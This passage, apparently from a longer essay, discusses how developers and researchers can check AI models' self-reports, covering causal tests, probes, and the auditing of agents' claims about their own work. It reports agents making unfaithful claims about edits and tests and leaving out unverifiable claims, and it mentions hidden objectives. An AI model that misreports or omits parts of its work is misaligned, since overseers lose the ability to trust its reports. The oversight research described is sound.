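To test whether the email model marked a message as fraud because of the misspelt address, a developer can correct the spelling and leave everything else alone. If the model no longer marks the email, the misspelling made a difference. If it still does, the stated reason is in doubt but not refuted, because the email may contain another sign of fraud that would have been enough by itself, such as a request for bank details. The developer can remove that sign too, then restore only the misspelling and see whether the model marks the email again. Even a successful test shows only that the address mattered. To confirm the claim "I marked it only because of the address", the developer would also have to show that no other feature of the email contributed.

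Barez and colleagues recommend applying similar tests inside the network. To check a self-report that a particular feature drove the model's answer (here, a pattern of internal activity that represents misspelling), researchers can switch that feature off and see whether the answer changes. Switching off part of a network can also disrupt it in general, so they should compare the result with the effect of switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength.

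Researchers can also substitute information instead of removing it. If the model says it relied on the sender's address, they can replace its internal record of that address with the record of a genuine one. This is a more demanding test because researchers must predict a specific new answer, which general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking the model's explanation with other methods, such as a small program trained to detect whether the information was present inside the network.

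Rephrasing the question takes less effort. If the model cites the address when a developer asks "Why did you mark this?" and the request for bank details when she asks "What made this suspicious?", at least one explanation is incomplete. But agreement between its answers adds little support, because a model can learn one plausible explanation and give it every time. Similarly, the man from Mill Road could not corroborate his confession by repeating it to his sister.

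A developer might give more weight to explanations that the model is confident about, but she first has to check whether its confidence is accurate. About 90% of the explanations in which the model claimed 90% confidence should match what the other tests reveal. Checking this requires a large set of explanations that someone has already tested. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may judge its confidence well on simple questions of fact but badly on its own reasoning, so good results on facts don't show that its confidence in its explanations is accurate.

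These procedures are recommendations, and a self-report that passes all of them is still not proof. Barez and colleagues think that self-reports are most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can test, and that a self-report alone can never show that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

Suppose a model reports that it gives a lot of weight to noise when choosing washing machines. The weight that drives its choices may also cause the report, or the model might give that answer because most people dislike noisy machines, and the answer happens to be right. Atkinson and colleagues call a report "faithful" if it is accurate, and "grounded" if what it describes causes it. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both. A faithful but ungrounded report resembles an accurate detail in a contaminated confession.

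If further training made the model indifferent to noise, a grounded report would change too, but a report based on what people usually prefer would stay the same and become false.

To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made choices that fitted their character's hidden weights, but only one described its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each small component of the added training contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. If the same components matter for both, the choices and the reports probably have a common cause. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity.

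The researchers then tested this directly by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of that behaviour. Neither test required anyone to read the reports, so in principle the method would work even on a report in a language nobody understood.

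The score cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Accurate and inaccurate models had overlapping scores, and if the scores were normally distributed, about one accurate model in six would score below the average for inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence that a model's reports are accurate but a low score as only weak evidence that they are not. All the accurate models were built on a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, so the main comparison can't fully separate the effects of grounding from those of longer training. The researchers could validate the score only because they had chosen the hidden weights themselves, which nobody can do for a model's unease.

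### What a number from 0 to 9 measures

Researchers sometimes ask models to rate their internal states. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with measurements inside eight models during 100 ten-turn conversations per model. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they told a model to respond as if it were happy and then as if it were sad, and found the direction in its internal activity that best separated the two. When they pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, another model comparing the responses usually detected the expected change in tone.

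After each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its states from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was. Over a conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Only the wellbeing ratings were consistently related to the probe reading from before the question, and the relationship was weak. Even in the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relationship, the earlier reading explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. Readings taken just after the question explained 13.6%.

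The question typically moved the reading by about three standard deviations, compared with the same point after an ordinary message from the user. A question about the length of the model's last response moved it just as much, so the shift did not depend on asking about feelings. These questions altered the state that the researchers wanted to measure, whereas an officer who lets slip a detail contaminates the suspect's answer.

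Pushing a model's activity along a probe's direction moved the matching rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But in the two models where the researchers also tried random directions, only half of the effects were larger than all the random ones. The ratings were also not specific to their matching probes. A rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, about as often as random matching would produce, although a more sensitive test found a slight preference for the right probe. In one model, the wellbeing rating was closely related to the interest probe and hardly at all to the wellbeing probe.

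Martorell and Bianchi tested one wording of each question on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion a model expresses rather than a state behind it. Even a perfect match between rating and probe would therefore confirm only that the model's activity resembled its activity when writing in a happy tone, not that the model felt happy.

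### Where checking each claim falls short

When users disputed a claim in the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, settling it typically took three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time, including any repairs. Checking a model's stated reason against what happens inside the network requires specialists and access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually does not have.

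Some claims also have no adequate record. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. Agents had already conceded that something was wrong with those claims, so the gaps in the records did not mean the claims were sound.

Tools that check claims also need to be tested. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then had a person judge 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model judged 67% of them to be supported, and the person only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported. Yang and colleagues' checker did much better, catching 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, if their own annotations are right. Those annotations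 also involve judgement. For example, the checker flagged an agent's claim that installing a package had created the usual file listing versions, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted the claim.

A developer may also confirm only what is easy to confirm. If she finds the test run and both edits in the log, she has confirmed three of the agent's four claims, and the fourth may look safer than it is. An agent could avoid the problem by leaving out the fourth claim. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage such omissions. Before reading the report, the developer should therefore list what she needs to know, then treat any point it doesn't cover as an open question.

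### Checking some claims singly and sampling the rest

Defenders of claim-by-claim checking reply that not every claim needs an equally thorough check. A developer can check each high-stakes claim individually and a random sample of the others. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the depth of checking to the decision the report supports. An agent's claim that it "changed nothing else" deserves a full check if the agent worked on a live payment system, but hardly any if it worked on a copy that the developer will delete.

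Barez and colleagues propose a similar scheme for checking the explanations that AI systems produce of other neural networks. People review a random sample, perhaps 5%, along with any explanations that automatic checks have flagged. The reviewers don't know which explanations were flagged, so a flag can't influence their judgement. Explanations that are inconsistent or concern safety go to a person.

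At the error rates in Yang and colleagues' study, about 205 of every 1,000 claims in agents' reports would be unfaithful. The automated checker would flag about 196 claims, 178 of them correctly, and miss 27 unfaithful ones. If people then reviewed every flagged claim and a random 5% of the other 804, they would look at 236 claims instead of 1,000. They would probably find only one or two of the 27 that the checker missed.

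Random sampling therefore does little to correct individual errors, but it helps the developer notice if the checker starts to miss more of them, for instance after someone updates the agent. If she leaves a dangerous claim in the sampled group and the checker doesn't flag it, the claim has a 95% chance of escaping review, so the scheme depends on sorting the claims correctly at the start. Judges have the same difficulty deciding which facts in a confession are essential.

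A sample also supports only claims of the same kind, so checking a model's claims about its edits provides little evidence about its reasons or whether it will keep its promise never to leak a message. The developer cannot build a similar sample of claims about unease or happiness until someone finds a way to check such claims.
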